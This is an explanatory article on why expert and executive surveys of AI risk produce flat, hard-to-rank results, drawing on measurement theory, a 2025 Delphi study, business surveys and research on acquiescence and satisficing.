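# Why surveys of experts and executives rate all AI risks alike, and which methods separate them better

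## What a risk survey measures and what it means to tell risks apart

A risk survey is a questionnaire in which people judge a list of possible harms. For artificial intelligence, the list usually runs from familiar problems, such as privacy loss and misinformation, to powerful systems that pursue the wrong goals. Each entry on the list is called a risk item, and the organisers publish the average score or share of votes it receives.

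Some of these surveys go to AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from researchers who had published AI papers. Other surveys cover AI as one risk among many. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* used 1,302 responses from risk specialists and leaders in business, government, universities and civil society. The Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* surveyed 804 people, including 316 chief information security officers and 105 chief executives.

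Survey results matter to anyone who has to divide limited money and staff time among risks, such as a security chief with one budget for data leaks and fraud, or a regulator deciding which rule to draft first. NIST, the US standards agency, writes in *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, that AI risks are not all the same and that organisations that expect to eliminate every one may waste scarce resources. A survey helps with these decisions only if the average scores for different risks differ enough to guide a choice. If they don't, the result is flat. In measurement theory, a survey's ability to tell items apart is called discrimination, which here has nothing to do with unfair treatment.

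### Ratings, rankings and what they are about

A rating is a score that a respondent gives to one item at a time on a fixed scale. The scale is usually a Likert scale, an ordered set of answer labels that researchers code as numbers. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), for example, participants rated their concern about twelve AI risk domains from 1 ("Not concerned at all") to 5 ("Very concerned"). A respondent could give all twelve domains the same rating.

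A ranking puts the items in order. Organisers can ask respondents for one directly, sort the average ratings, or count votes. The World Economic Forum uses two of these methods in one questionnaire. Respondents pick the one risk out of 33 that they think is most likely to present a material crisis in the coming year, and the Forum counts the picks. They also rate the severity of all 33 risks from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten, and the Forum takes a simple average of the ratings.

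Those two questions differ in format and in criterion, the property that respondents judge. Likelihood is the chance that something happens within a stated period. Severity is how bad the consequences would be. NIST defines risk as a composite of the two, and the simplest composite is their product, expected harm. A fourth possible criterion is priority for spending, which also depends on what the money could achieve.

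Many AI surveys ask about none of these and instead ask how concerned respondents are. That question is easy to answer, but the answers are hard to interpret. Suppose one risk has a 50% chance of causing $2 million in losses, and another has a 1% chance of causing $100 million. Expected harm is $1 million in both cases. Respondents who all accept these figures can still rate the risks differently. Someone who thinks about frequency will worry more about the first, someone who thinks about worst cases will worry more about the second, and someone who multiplies probability by loss will give them the same score.

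In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% of respondents thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same of dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. False information may score high because people see it every day, and engineered viruses because a single case could be catastrophic. The researchers acknowledge that their results can't show whether a scenario scored high for being disastrous, likely or both. A risk's rank can also change greatly depending on the criterion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), overreliance on AI came eighth among experts' top concerns and twentieth by severity.

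### A model of a single rating

To see how averages come out flat, it helps to split one rating into parts. The method comes from generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory that separates the sources of error in a score. In its simplest form, which the National Council on Measurement in Education sets out in *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), the model for a risk survey reads:

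score = overall mean + respondent effect + risk effect + residual

Suppose the mean over all respondents and all risks is 3.6 on a five-point scale. One respondent worries more than most people about everything, which gives a respondent effect of +0.5. The group rates data poisoning (the planting of corrupted examples in a model's training data) slightly below the average risk, which gives a risk effect of −0.1. The predicted score is therefore 3.6 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 4.0. The respondent gives data poisoning a 5, so the residual is +1.0.

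A test is usually meant to tell apart the people who answer it. In a risk survey, the respondents are instead the measuring instrument, and the aim is to tell the risks apart. The course notes *Generalizability Theory* describe a principle of symmetry that permits this, since it lets a researcher treat any part of the design as the object of measurement.

Now take the average for each risk over n respondents. If everybody rates every risk, the respondent effects add the same amount to each average and drop out of any comparison. A panel of worriers lifts the whole list and leaves the order alone. The residuals do not drop out, but they partly cancel, and their variance shrinks from V_residual to V_residual / n. With V_risk for the variance of the risk effects, the reliability of the risk averages is:

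reliability = V_risk / (V_risk + V_residual / n)

The value lies between 0 and 1. It is roughly the correlation to expect between the survey's list of averages and the list from a repeat of the survey with a new panel of the same size and kind.

Suppose the risk effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 points and the residuals a standard deviation of 1 point, so their variances are 0.04 and 1. With 50 respondents, reliability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.02), or about 0.67. With 272 respondents, it rises to about 0.92. Saeri and colleagues recruited a panel of that size, though each expert rated severity only for risks within their expertise. The table also gives the chance that the averages put two risks in the right order when their true averages differ by 0.2 points, assuming normally distributed residuals.

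| Respondents | Reliability | Chance of ordering the pair correctly | True gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 56% | 0.2 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 84% | 0.2 |
| 272 | 0.92 | 99% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | over 99.9% | 0.2 |

A single respondent puts the two risks in the right order barely more often than a coin toss would, while a large panel almost always does. More respondents make the order stable, but the gap in the last column stays at one twentieth of the range of a five-point scale. Small panels exaggerate the separation between risks because noise spreads out the average ratings. In this example, the standard deviation of the averages is about 0.24 with 50 respondents and 0.21 with 272. A survey can therefore have high reliability and statistically significant differences between its items, but still be too flat to help someone allocate a budget.

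The formula describes the order of the risks but not their general level. NCME distinguishes relative error, which affects how items compare with each other, from absolute error, which also affects the level of the scores. Whether average concern is 3.6 or 4.1 depends partly on who chose to answer, and O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%. Respondent effects also cancel out only when everyone rates every risk. If specialists rate only the risks in their own field, and one field attracts more anxious people than another, that difference affects the comparison between risks.

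Reliability also does not show that the answers are correct. If every respondent overrates deepfakes after reading the same alarming headlines, that shared mistake becomes part of the risk effect and raises reliability.

### Three explanations of a flat result

A small V_risk can arise in quite different ways, and the remedy depends on which of them is at work.

A survey may hide large differences that respondents see between risks. They may give two such risks equal scores, perhaps because they tend to endorse whatever a questionnaire presents (acquiescence), or because both risks reach the top of the scale. A respondent who thinks one risk would do a hundred times as much damage as another, but considers both very serious, may well give each a 5.

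The risks may also be similar on the criterion in question, in which case a flat result is accurate. But people who cannot tell two risks apart also have little reason to score them differently, and their middling scores are weak evidence of how dangerous the risks are. NIST cautions that an inability to measure AI risks appropriately does not imply that a system poses either a high or a low risk.

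Risks can also get similar averages because respondents disagree and their differences cancel out. If half of 100 respondents rate job losses 5 and loss of control over AI 1, and the other half do the reverse, both risks average 3. Each person separates the two risks as far as the scale allows, yet the risk effects are zero and all of the variation is in the residual. Averaging each half separately would show the disagreement, whereas doubling the panel would not.

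Real groups also differ in this way, though less neatly. In the World Economic Forum's cybersecurity survey, chief executives ranked cyber-enabled fraud and phishing as their top concern, while chief information security officers ranked ransomware first. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to write down their single biggest worry about AI, the most common category, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. This spread could mean that respondents had clear but different priorities. It could also mean that they saw several risks as nearly equal and named whichever came to mind, because respondents can't report a near-tie when asked for only one worry.

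The residual mixes disagreement with noise. A residual of +1.0 may reflect a settled conviction that the group underrates data poisoning, or it may reflect a careless click. With one answer per person per risk, no calculation can separate the two. NCME calls the general case "the problem of one", in which a design with only a single condition of some kind confuses effects that repetition would separate. Here the missing repetition is a second occasion. If the organisers asked the same people the same question a month later, convictions should reappear and careless clicks mostly should not.

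The three explanations also predict different results when the survey method changes. If the scale causes the similar ratings, the same people should separate the risks when asked in another way. If disagreement causes them, individual answers should be widely spread, with consistent patterns within professions or schools of thought. Real similarity is harder to establish, because a format that forces respondents to choose will produce an order whether or not they see a difference. The published averages cannot show which explanation is correct, and more than one can apply to the same survey.

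### Why setting priorities takes more than an order

Even a perfectly stable ranking doesn't show how far apart the items are. For the *Allianz Risk Barometer 2026*, an annual survey, the insurer Allianz Commercial polled 3,338 risk experts, who each chose up to three risks. Cyber incidents came first with 42% of responses, AI second with 32% and business interruption third with 29%. The first gap is ten percentage points and the second is three, but both are one place in the ranking. The percentages show how many respondents chose each risk, so a risk chosen by 42% doesn't necessarily threaten more damage than one chosen by 32%.

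For making decisions, the size of a risk is the harm expected from it, measured in money, lives or some other unit. Survey ratings are not in such units, so a gap of 0.2 points between two risks could mean a 5% difference in expected harm or a tenfold one, depending on how respondents use the scale.

Knowing the size of each risk is still not enough to set a budget, because the largest risk is not always the best place to spend the next dollar. Suppose a company expects to lose $10 million a year to fraud and $2 million to leaks of confidential data through chatbots. It already spends heavily on fraud controls, and another $500,000 would cut fraud losses by only 1%, or $100,000. The same sum spent on leaks, where no controls exist yet, would halve those losses, saving $1 million. Leaks are the better investment even though fraud is the larger risk, because spending on them has a higher marginal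 value, meaning the reduction in expected harm from one more unit of money or time. A budget does the most good when the next unit would reduce expected harm by about the same amount whichever risk it was spent on. Spending in proportion to expected harm meets that condition only in special cases, such as when each doubling of spending on any risk removes the same fraction of that risk's original harm.

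Official guidance lets organisations consider more than the size of a risk when they decide how to treat it. NIST calls for the most urgent attention to the risks that an organisation determines to be highest, but in its *AI RMF Core* (2023) it also tells organisations to prioritise treatment by impact, likelihood "and available resources or methods". Under ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, organisations should set their own criteria for judging how significant a risk is, and should weigh a treatment's potential benefits against its costs, effort and disadvantages (ISO, 2018). The standard's clauses on evaluation and treatment contain no ranking formula and no rule that effort should follow expected harm, although Saeri and colleagues attribute such a rule to it. Both documents are due for revision.

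AI researchers make the same distinction when asked about each part separately. Grace and colleagues asked three questions about a problem that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had described, in which an advanced AI system does exactly what a request says but not what the person meant. In 2023, 54% of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder or much harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than those other problems. A funder who saw only the importance ratings would have misjudged how much priority these researchers thought the problem should get now.

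## How flat the results are in recent surveys of AI risk

How flat expert opinion looks depends a good deal on which measure a reader sees. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, the five AI risks with the highest average severity scored 3.49, 3.49, 3.49, 3.47 and 3.44 out of 5, so those averages are almost no help in picking a top priority. The same answers also give each risk a probability of catastrophe, and those probabilities range from 12.8% to 21.5%. When the same experts named their top concerns, some risks drew far more votes than others.

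### How the Delphi study worked

In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey in rounds. After each round, they see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis.

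The experts judged 24 risks, from toxic content to AI-enabled weapons. To measure severity, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the project, asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" between 2025 and 2030, and experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels. The definitions of these levels covered ten kinds of harm, two of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
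|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

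The other eight kinds of harm included damage to privacy, democratic norms and the environment. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level that any of those harms reached.

Each expert answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

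Mean severity is the average of the level numbers, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic, weighted by the percentage assigned to each level. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with 20% on negligible, 30% on minor, 30% on substantial, 15% on severe and 5% on catastrophic. The five levels contribute 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, which add up to a mean severity of 2.55.

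### Two summaries of the same answers

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Experts in that field | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
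| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could let an AI system cause mass harm. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

Dangerous capabilities score 1.5% higher than false information on mean severity, but 68% higher on probability of catastrophe. Most of this difference is lost in the mean because each step up the severity scale adds one point, while the financial losses grow about a hundredfold with each step.

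Similar mean severity scores can correspond to very different expected losses. In a written comment on discrimination by AI systems, one expert put 70 points on substantial harm, 30 on severe harm and none on catastrophe. This gives a mean severity of 3.3, only 0.19 below the panel's score for dangerous capabilities. But the expert's answer implies an expected loss of at most $3.1 billion, with every loss at the top of its band. The panel's 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities implies at least $21.5 billion, with every catastrophe at the bottom of its band.

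The order of the risks also depends on how the answers are summarized. The panel gave misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, about a 17% chance of catastrophe. False information had a lower chance but made the top five by mean severity, while misalignment did not. MIT's *Severity Rankings*, an interactive page for the project, sorts risks by the catastrophic level by default, so its readers and readers of the paper can draw different priorities from the same answers.

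The intervals around all five probabilities overlap, but that alone does not show that any two risks are equal. The 8.7-point gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is about 2.6 times its standard error, if the two groups of raters are treated as independent. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in a hundred comparisons. But five risks make ten pairs, and after a correction for ten comparisons, even this gap, the largest, just misses the usual 5% threshold. The results are fair evidence that the experts thought false information less likely to end in catastrophe than dangerous capabilities, but very little evidence for any order among dangerous capabilities, weapons and power centralisation.

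Disagreement among raters explains much of the uncertainty. With 120 raters, the interval for dangerous capabilities implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, which is larger than the average. Since answers can't go below zero, a spread that wide requires many low answers and some very high ones. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

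The probabilities vary more across all 24 risks than within the top five, but still not by much. Eighteen risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. All 24 stayed above 5% even with mitigations, so the other six presumably fell between 5% and 10% without them. That puts the highest probability between two and four times the lowest, even though the list includes both AI-enabled weapons and AI systems that work less well for some groups of people.

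The response format may have contributed to this. A respondent with no idea about a risk can put 20 points on each level, which gives a mean severity of 3.0 and a 20% chance of catastrophe, close to the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities. The more respondents lean towards an even spread, the closer together the risks' scores will be. Experts may also hesitate to put zero on the worst outcome. One thought toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years, but still gave that outcome a small probability.

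The count of eighteen also depends on how severity is defined. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to the severity definitions could move a risk across it. After pilot tests, they raised the threshold for catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because estimates already put current damage from some risks above the lower figure. They also doubt that different kinds of harm at the same level are equally severe. A permanent authoritarian regime, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million deaths at its level.

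The panel did report large differences elsewhere in the questionnaire. Mean severity was 0.36 to 0.53 points lower under pragmatic mitigations than under business as usual, depending on the risk. The median fall, 0.44, is almost nine times the gap between the first and fifth risks. This is weak evidence of careful judgement, because the scenario's description strongly suggested that scores should be lower. Ratings of vulnerability are better evidence, because the question didn't suggest an answer. On a five-point scale, experts gave AI users and affected members of the public medians of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and gave companies that supply computing power and data a median of 2 for most. Their ratings differed widely between parties, but changed little from risk to risk for any one party.

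### Different experts for different risks

Experts rated severity only in their own fields, so each risk had a different set of raters, from 163 specialists for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. If specialists in dangerous capabilities tend to rate any risk 0.1 points more severe than specialists in false information do, that difference would be twice the gap between the two risks' ratings.

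The panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from environmental harm was 12% with mitigations in place, the same as for weapons and cyberattacks. These averages don't show whether the panel saw the risks as equally dangerous or the 34 environmental specialists were an unusually worried group.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially concerned about their own field. If so, having each risk rated by its own specialists would tend to flatten the list. Scores would rise the most for risks that most experts consider minor, because the outsiders who would have scored them low don't rate them.

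Analysts could check some of this with the published data. The numbers of specialists for the 24 risks add up to 2,296, so the average expert claimed knowledge of about eight risks. For many pairs of risks, analysts should be able to compare scores from only the experts who rated both, which would remove the effect of each expert's general level of worry.

The makeup of the panel affects the level of the scores more than the gaps between them. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. The participants were specialists with no tested forecasting record, and earlier research found that such experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than proven forecasters do.

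Some of the similarity may be real, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, by Burnham, quotes study co-author Peter Slattery calling competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Three categories that each score 3.49 may therefore partly describe the same disasters. Overlap would also make the probabilities more plausible, since eighteen independent risks with a 10% chance each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about that combined probability, and they caution against inferring that it is high, since catastrophes from different risks are probably correlated.

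### What the same experts chose as their top concerns

For one question, all 272 experts saw the full list of risks and picked up to three that most concerned them over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and large-scale disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Loss of consensus reality (the breakdown of a shared sense of what is true) tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6%.

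If everyone had picked three risks at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk, and a risk would rarely have exceeded 18%. The top five were all well above 18% and averaged 23.1%, while the other nineteen averaged at most 9.7%. These results are much less flat than the severity scores, and differences between specialist groups can't explain them, because everyone chose from the same list.

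Almost three quarters of the experts left out the leading risk, so they are far from a consensus. The gap between first and fifth place is 5.2 points, with a standard error of about 4, so a new panel could easily rank the top five differently.

False information ranked fifth by severity but was not among the top five concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked twelve places higher as a concern than by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks come to mind more easily when people think outside their own field, or that experts care about things the severity definitions leave out. The severity question asked specialists for a distribution, while the concern question asked the entire panel for a choice, so the rankings alone cannot show whether the criterion, the format or the respondents caused the differences.

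### How question formats limit the gaps in business surveys

Surveys of executives and security staff tend to use simpler questions, and the format of a question limits how far apart the results can be. In a 2026 survey by the security company Bitdefender, the top three threats drew 55.9%, 53.5% and 52.5% of respondents, a spread of only 3.4 percentage points. These shares total well over 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one threat.

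When people can tick every threat that worries them, those who tick the whole list raise every total but add nothing to the gaps between them. Suppose 40% of respondents do that, and among the other 60%, 26.5% choose one threat and 20.8% choose another. The totals are then 55.9% and 52.5%, the same as for Bitdefender's first and third threats. The selective respondents chose the first threat over a quarter more often than the other, but its lead in the totals is only about 6%. Percentages like Bitdefender's could result from this kind of ticking, but they are equally consistent with nobody seeing much difference between the threats.

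Limiting the number of choices stops respondents from ticking every risk. The consultancy PwC, for example, used top-five lists in a 2026 survey of 3,934 leaders. But if organisers only count how many lists include each risk, a respondent's first choice counts no more than their fifth. The table shows what the common formats would produce if every respondent ranked the same risks in the same order.

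| Format | Example | Result if everyone agreed on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one | World Economic Forum, most likely crisis | The top risk gets 100% and all others tie at 0% |
| Pick up to three | Saeri and colleagues, top concerns | The top three tie at 100%, if everyone uses all three picks |
| List five | PwC | The top five tie at 100% |
| Tick all that apply | Common in security surveys | Every risk above the shared threshold for worry ties at 100% |
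| Rate from 1 to 7 | World Economic Forum, severity | Risks tie wherever respondents give them the same number |

If all respondents ranked the risks in the same order, a survey that asked each of them to pick five would show a five-way tie at the top, even if the first risk were a hundred times worse than the fifth. Two leading risks get different scores only when some people choose one and leave out the other. In the Allianz survey, for example, cyber incidents lead AI by ten points, which is the share of respondents who named cyber incidents but not AI, minus the share who named AI but not cyber incidents.

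Ratings avoid this problem but give each respondent few scores to spread across a long list. Anyone who scores the World Economic Forum's 33 risks from 1 to 7 must give at least five of them the same number. The average ratings of two risks can differ by at most six points, and only if every respondent gives one risk a 7 and the other a 1.

Gaps are also hard to compare across question formats. When respondents pick one risk out of 33, the average share is about 3%, so a three-point lead could mean twice as many votes. When shares are around 55%, as in Bitdefender's results, three points is a small difference.

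Bitdefender sells security products and PwC sells advice, so both sponsors benefit if executives are worried. That is a reason for caution about how high the percentages are, but it explains less about why they are so close together.

### Do experts separate risks better than the public?

Some evidence suggests that experts see finer distinctions than other people. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios on six-point scales for likelihood within ten years, personal risk, benefit and overall value.

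Experts and the public broadly agreed about which scenarios were more likely, with a correlation of 0.73 between their average ratings, but the experts' averages were much more spread out. Experts thought AI was more likely to improve health and become humorous than the public did, and less likely to destroy humanity or escape human control. Brauner and colleagues take the wider spread as a sign that experts have a more differentiated view.

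Sample size probably explains part of why the experts' averages are more spread out than the public's. Each person rated 15 scenarios, so each scenario received about 25 expert ratings and 232 public ratings. Converted to a scale from −100 to +100, the likelihood ratings had a standard deviation of about 67 points in both groups. If ratings of a single scenario vary nearly that much, chance shifts a typical expert average by around 13 points and a public average by around 4.

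The study also found that people who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit. The correlation was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among experts. Laypeople's answers fit better with a single favourable or unfavourable view of AI, while experts seem to have distinguished more between risk and benefit. In both groups, though, ratings of risk to oneself and risk to society were so strongly correlated that the researchers dropped risk to society from their analysis.

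This evidence has limited bearing on lists of AI risks. The ratings that varied more were of likelihood, and the scenarios included welcome developments as well as threats, so respondents had obvious differences to report. A list like the one in the Delphi study contains only items that earlier researchers had already classed as risks, so the ratings should be somewhat close even when respondents are good at telling the risks apart.

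Surveys give AI risks similar average severity scores, but experts distinguish among the risks more than those averages suggest. The Delphi results support a rough sorting. Three risks (weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and power centralisation) were in the top five both by mean severity and as top concerns, and each had an estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 18%. A regulator could reasonably start with those three. But the results don't reliably rank the three, or show whether they deserve twice or twenty times as much money as the risks at the bottom of the list.

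## Agreeing by habit and answering with little effort

The experts who gave five AI risks nearly the same severity may have weighed each one carefully and found them alike, or they may have answered with less care. Survey researchers have studied careless answering for more than fifty years, mostly among the general public, and two of the habits they describe could affect how people rate a list of risks. Some people agree with almost any statement in a questionnaire, and some give many items the same score because telling them apart is hard work.

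### How a busy respondent cuts corners

Psychologists usually divide answering a survey question into four steps: understanding it, recalling relevant facts, forming a judgement and choosing an answer. A security chief might be asked how concerned she is about data poisoning, on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely". She first has to decide whether the question covers only the models her company trains or also those it buys. She then recalls known attacks, judges how likely and how damaging one would be, and chooses between "very" and "extremely". She has to repeat these steps for each of the 24 risks in the survey.

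The respondent can take a shortcut at every step. She can react only to the word "poisoning", recall only last week's headline, or judge the risk by her general feeling about AI. The quickest shortcut is to tick the same box she ticked for the previous risk.

*Satisficing* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) takes its title from the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on a solution that is good enough. Jon Krosnick, a psychologist, later named three conditions that make satisficing more likely: a difficult task, low ability to do it and low motivation. Experts should have the ability, but surveys can require many judgments. In the Delphi study, the average expert had to judge about eight risks under two scenarios, with five percentages for each risk in each scenario, or about 80 in all.

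### Four patterns that are easy to confuse

Acquiescence is only one of several patterns that can make a list of risks look uniformly worrying.

| Pattern | Example | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Agrees that AI will increase fraud, and also that it will not | Answers change when the statement is reversed |
| Non-differentiation | Rates six risks 4, 4, 4, 3, 4, 4 | Many tied ratings |
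| Straightlining | Rates six risks 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | All ratings tied |
| Piling up at the top | Rates six risks 5, 4, 5, 5, 4, 5 | A high personal average |

Acquiescence, or agreeing by habit, can only occur when a question gives respondents something to agree with. "How concerned are you?" does not, and neither do the World Economic Forum's severity ratings or the percentages in the Delphi study. If those results differ too little between risks, acquiescence is not the reason, though respondents could still have given many risks the same score. Acquiescence is more likely to affect agree/disagree questions, yes/no questions and possibly tick-all-that-apply lists.

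Straightlining flattens averages less than one might expect. Like people who tick every box, straightliners add nothing to the gap between two risks. If they make up a share s of the panel, and everyone else sees an average gap of d points, then:

published gap = (1 − s) × d

If 10% of the panel straightlines, a 1-point gap between two risks' average ratings shrinks to 0.9. Shrinking it to 0.1 would take 90% of the panel. Straightlining alone can therefore explain a very flat list only if almost everyone does it. If low-effort answering is the cause, most of the flattening would have to come from milder corner-cutting, in which people separate one or two risks and rate the rest alike.

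### What happened when researchers removed the people who gave tied ratings

The best-known test of this idea used the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Interviewers gave about a third of the 1,468 respondents a card listing thirteen qualities a child might have, such as honesty, good manners and obedience, and asked them to rate each one from "not important at all" to "extremely important".

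Of the 468 people in the analysis, 9.8% gave all thirteen qualities the same rating, and about 42% gave at least nine the same rating. Krosnick and Alwin wanted to know whether these people's answers were hiding a pattern seen in earlier rankings. When asked to rank the qualities, people who valued conformity in children tended to put less weight on self-direction, such as curiosity about how things work. This opposition was much weaker in the ratings, with a correlation of −0.12.

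The two researchers then dropped respondents step by step, starting with the straightliners. The correlation stayed at −0.12 after that first step. It grew stronger as they also dropped people who had set only a few qualities apart from the rest, and reached −0.47 once they had removed everyone with eight or more tied ratings. In the journal version, *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* (1988), they concluded that ranking may be the better way to measure values. The hypothesis in the title is that correlations should be the same whichever question format a survey uses.

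The test is suggestive but partly circular. Choosing people whose ratings vary a lot favours those who rated one group of qualities high and the other low. A sample of such people will show a stronger negative correlation whatever caused the ties. Krosnick and Alwin ruled out a related problem, that the remaining sample had more varied values, but they did not rule out this selection effect.

Tied ratings don't prove low effort either. Someone who honestly found each quality either very or extremely important, with even odds of each, would give nine or more of the thirteen the same rating 27% of the time. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) calls the extreme case "valid straightlining", when respondents rate everything alike because everything on the list really is popular. A list of AI risks that specialists have already picked out as serious could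 also get uniform ratings, because respondents really are worried about all of them.

Education made more difference than interest in the subject. The variance of a person's thirteen ratings averaged 0.32 among people who had not finished high school and 0.63 among college graduates, which fits the idea that people with more practice at such tasks are less likely to settle for a good-enough answer. But parents, who presumably had more reason to think about children's qualities, distinguished between those qualities no better than people without children. So caring about a topic may not be enough to make someone rate it carefully.

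### Agreeing with a statement and with its opposite

Agree/disagree questions add a step to the usual four in answering a question. People asked whether they agree that "my health is excellent" must judge their health and then convert that judgement into a level of agreement. An item-specific question avoids this extra step by offering the answers directly: excellent, very good, good, fair or bad.

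Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, tested the two formats in four experiments within the European Social Survey. Respondents answered questions about the same three opinions twice, about an hour apart, and the researchers assigned the second format at random. The repeated answers let them separate variation due to the opinion itself from variation due to each person's habitual way of using a format and from random error. They call the share due to the opinion the question's quality.

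| Topic | Countries | Quality, item-specific | Quality, agree/disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' behaviour (two of three questions) | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.18–0.40 |
| Respondent's job | 10 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64 |
| How many immigrants to admit | 23 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.44–0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.21–0.47 |

In the experiment on jobs, the second format ran from "not at all true" to "very true". Item-specific questions scored higher in nearly every country and in either order. The main exception was a third question about doctors, on whether they keep the whole truth from patients. Its item-specific version scored only 0.21, against 0.48 for one of the agree/disagree versions. Saris and colleagues suspect that respondents didn't know what doctors were keeping from them. Clearer answer labels can't help when respondents lack the knowledge to answer, which may also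 be the case for many questions about future AI harms.

These figures measure how well a question separates people with different opinions, but a risk survey has to separate risks. Someone who agrees slightly more than other people with every statement raises the score of every risk by the same amount, so the gaps between risks stay the same until scores reach the top of the scale. Acquiescence narrows these gaps when people agree without making a judgement at all, and the formula for straightliners then applies.

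Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected in 2025), directly measured acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements. In six surveys in the United States and China, they gave some respondents a statement and others its negation. On 52 of 53 questions, belief in the original claim looked more common when people could express it by agreeing. The gap was especially large for the claim that the FBI director had told Congress about new emails on Hillary Clinton's server shortly before the 2016 election. When respondents could accept the claim by agreeing, 64% did, but only 22% did when they had to reject a denial. If acquiescence shifts the two figures equally in opposite directions, the best estimate is their midpoint, 43%, and acquiescence inflated the first figure by 21 points.

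Their article first reported that less educated people acquiesced more. But the survey company had entered −3105 as the education level of 14 respondents, and without those entries the result reversed. Highly educated people seemed to acquiesce the most, which would be a problem for surveys of experts. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias*, a replication from August 2025, found that on the original online platform, the average gap between the two wordings was about 12 percentage points and grew with education. On a better-vetted panel, it was about 5 points and had no link to education. The replication attributes the reversal to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, some of whom had probably claimed degrees they didn't have, and notes that attention checks alone don't fully solve the problem.

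### Fifty safety practices and hardly any disagreement

A survey on AI governance also found near-uniform agreement. In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 specialists to say what AGI labs should do, and 51 responded (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). AGI labs are the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Respondents rated up to 50 statements, 20 of them optional, from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree").

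On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a practice and 4.6% disagreed. Every practice had a positive average score, from 0.4 for notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model to 1.9 for assessing risks before deployment. Third-party audits, restrictions on use and red teaming (hiring outsiders to attack a model to find its flaws) all scored 1.8, so the scores are of little help to a lab deciding which of these to fund first.

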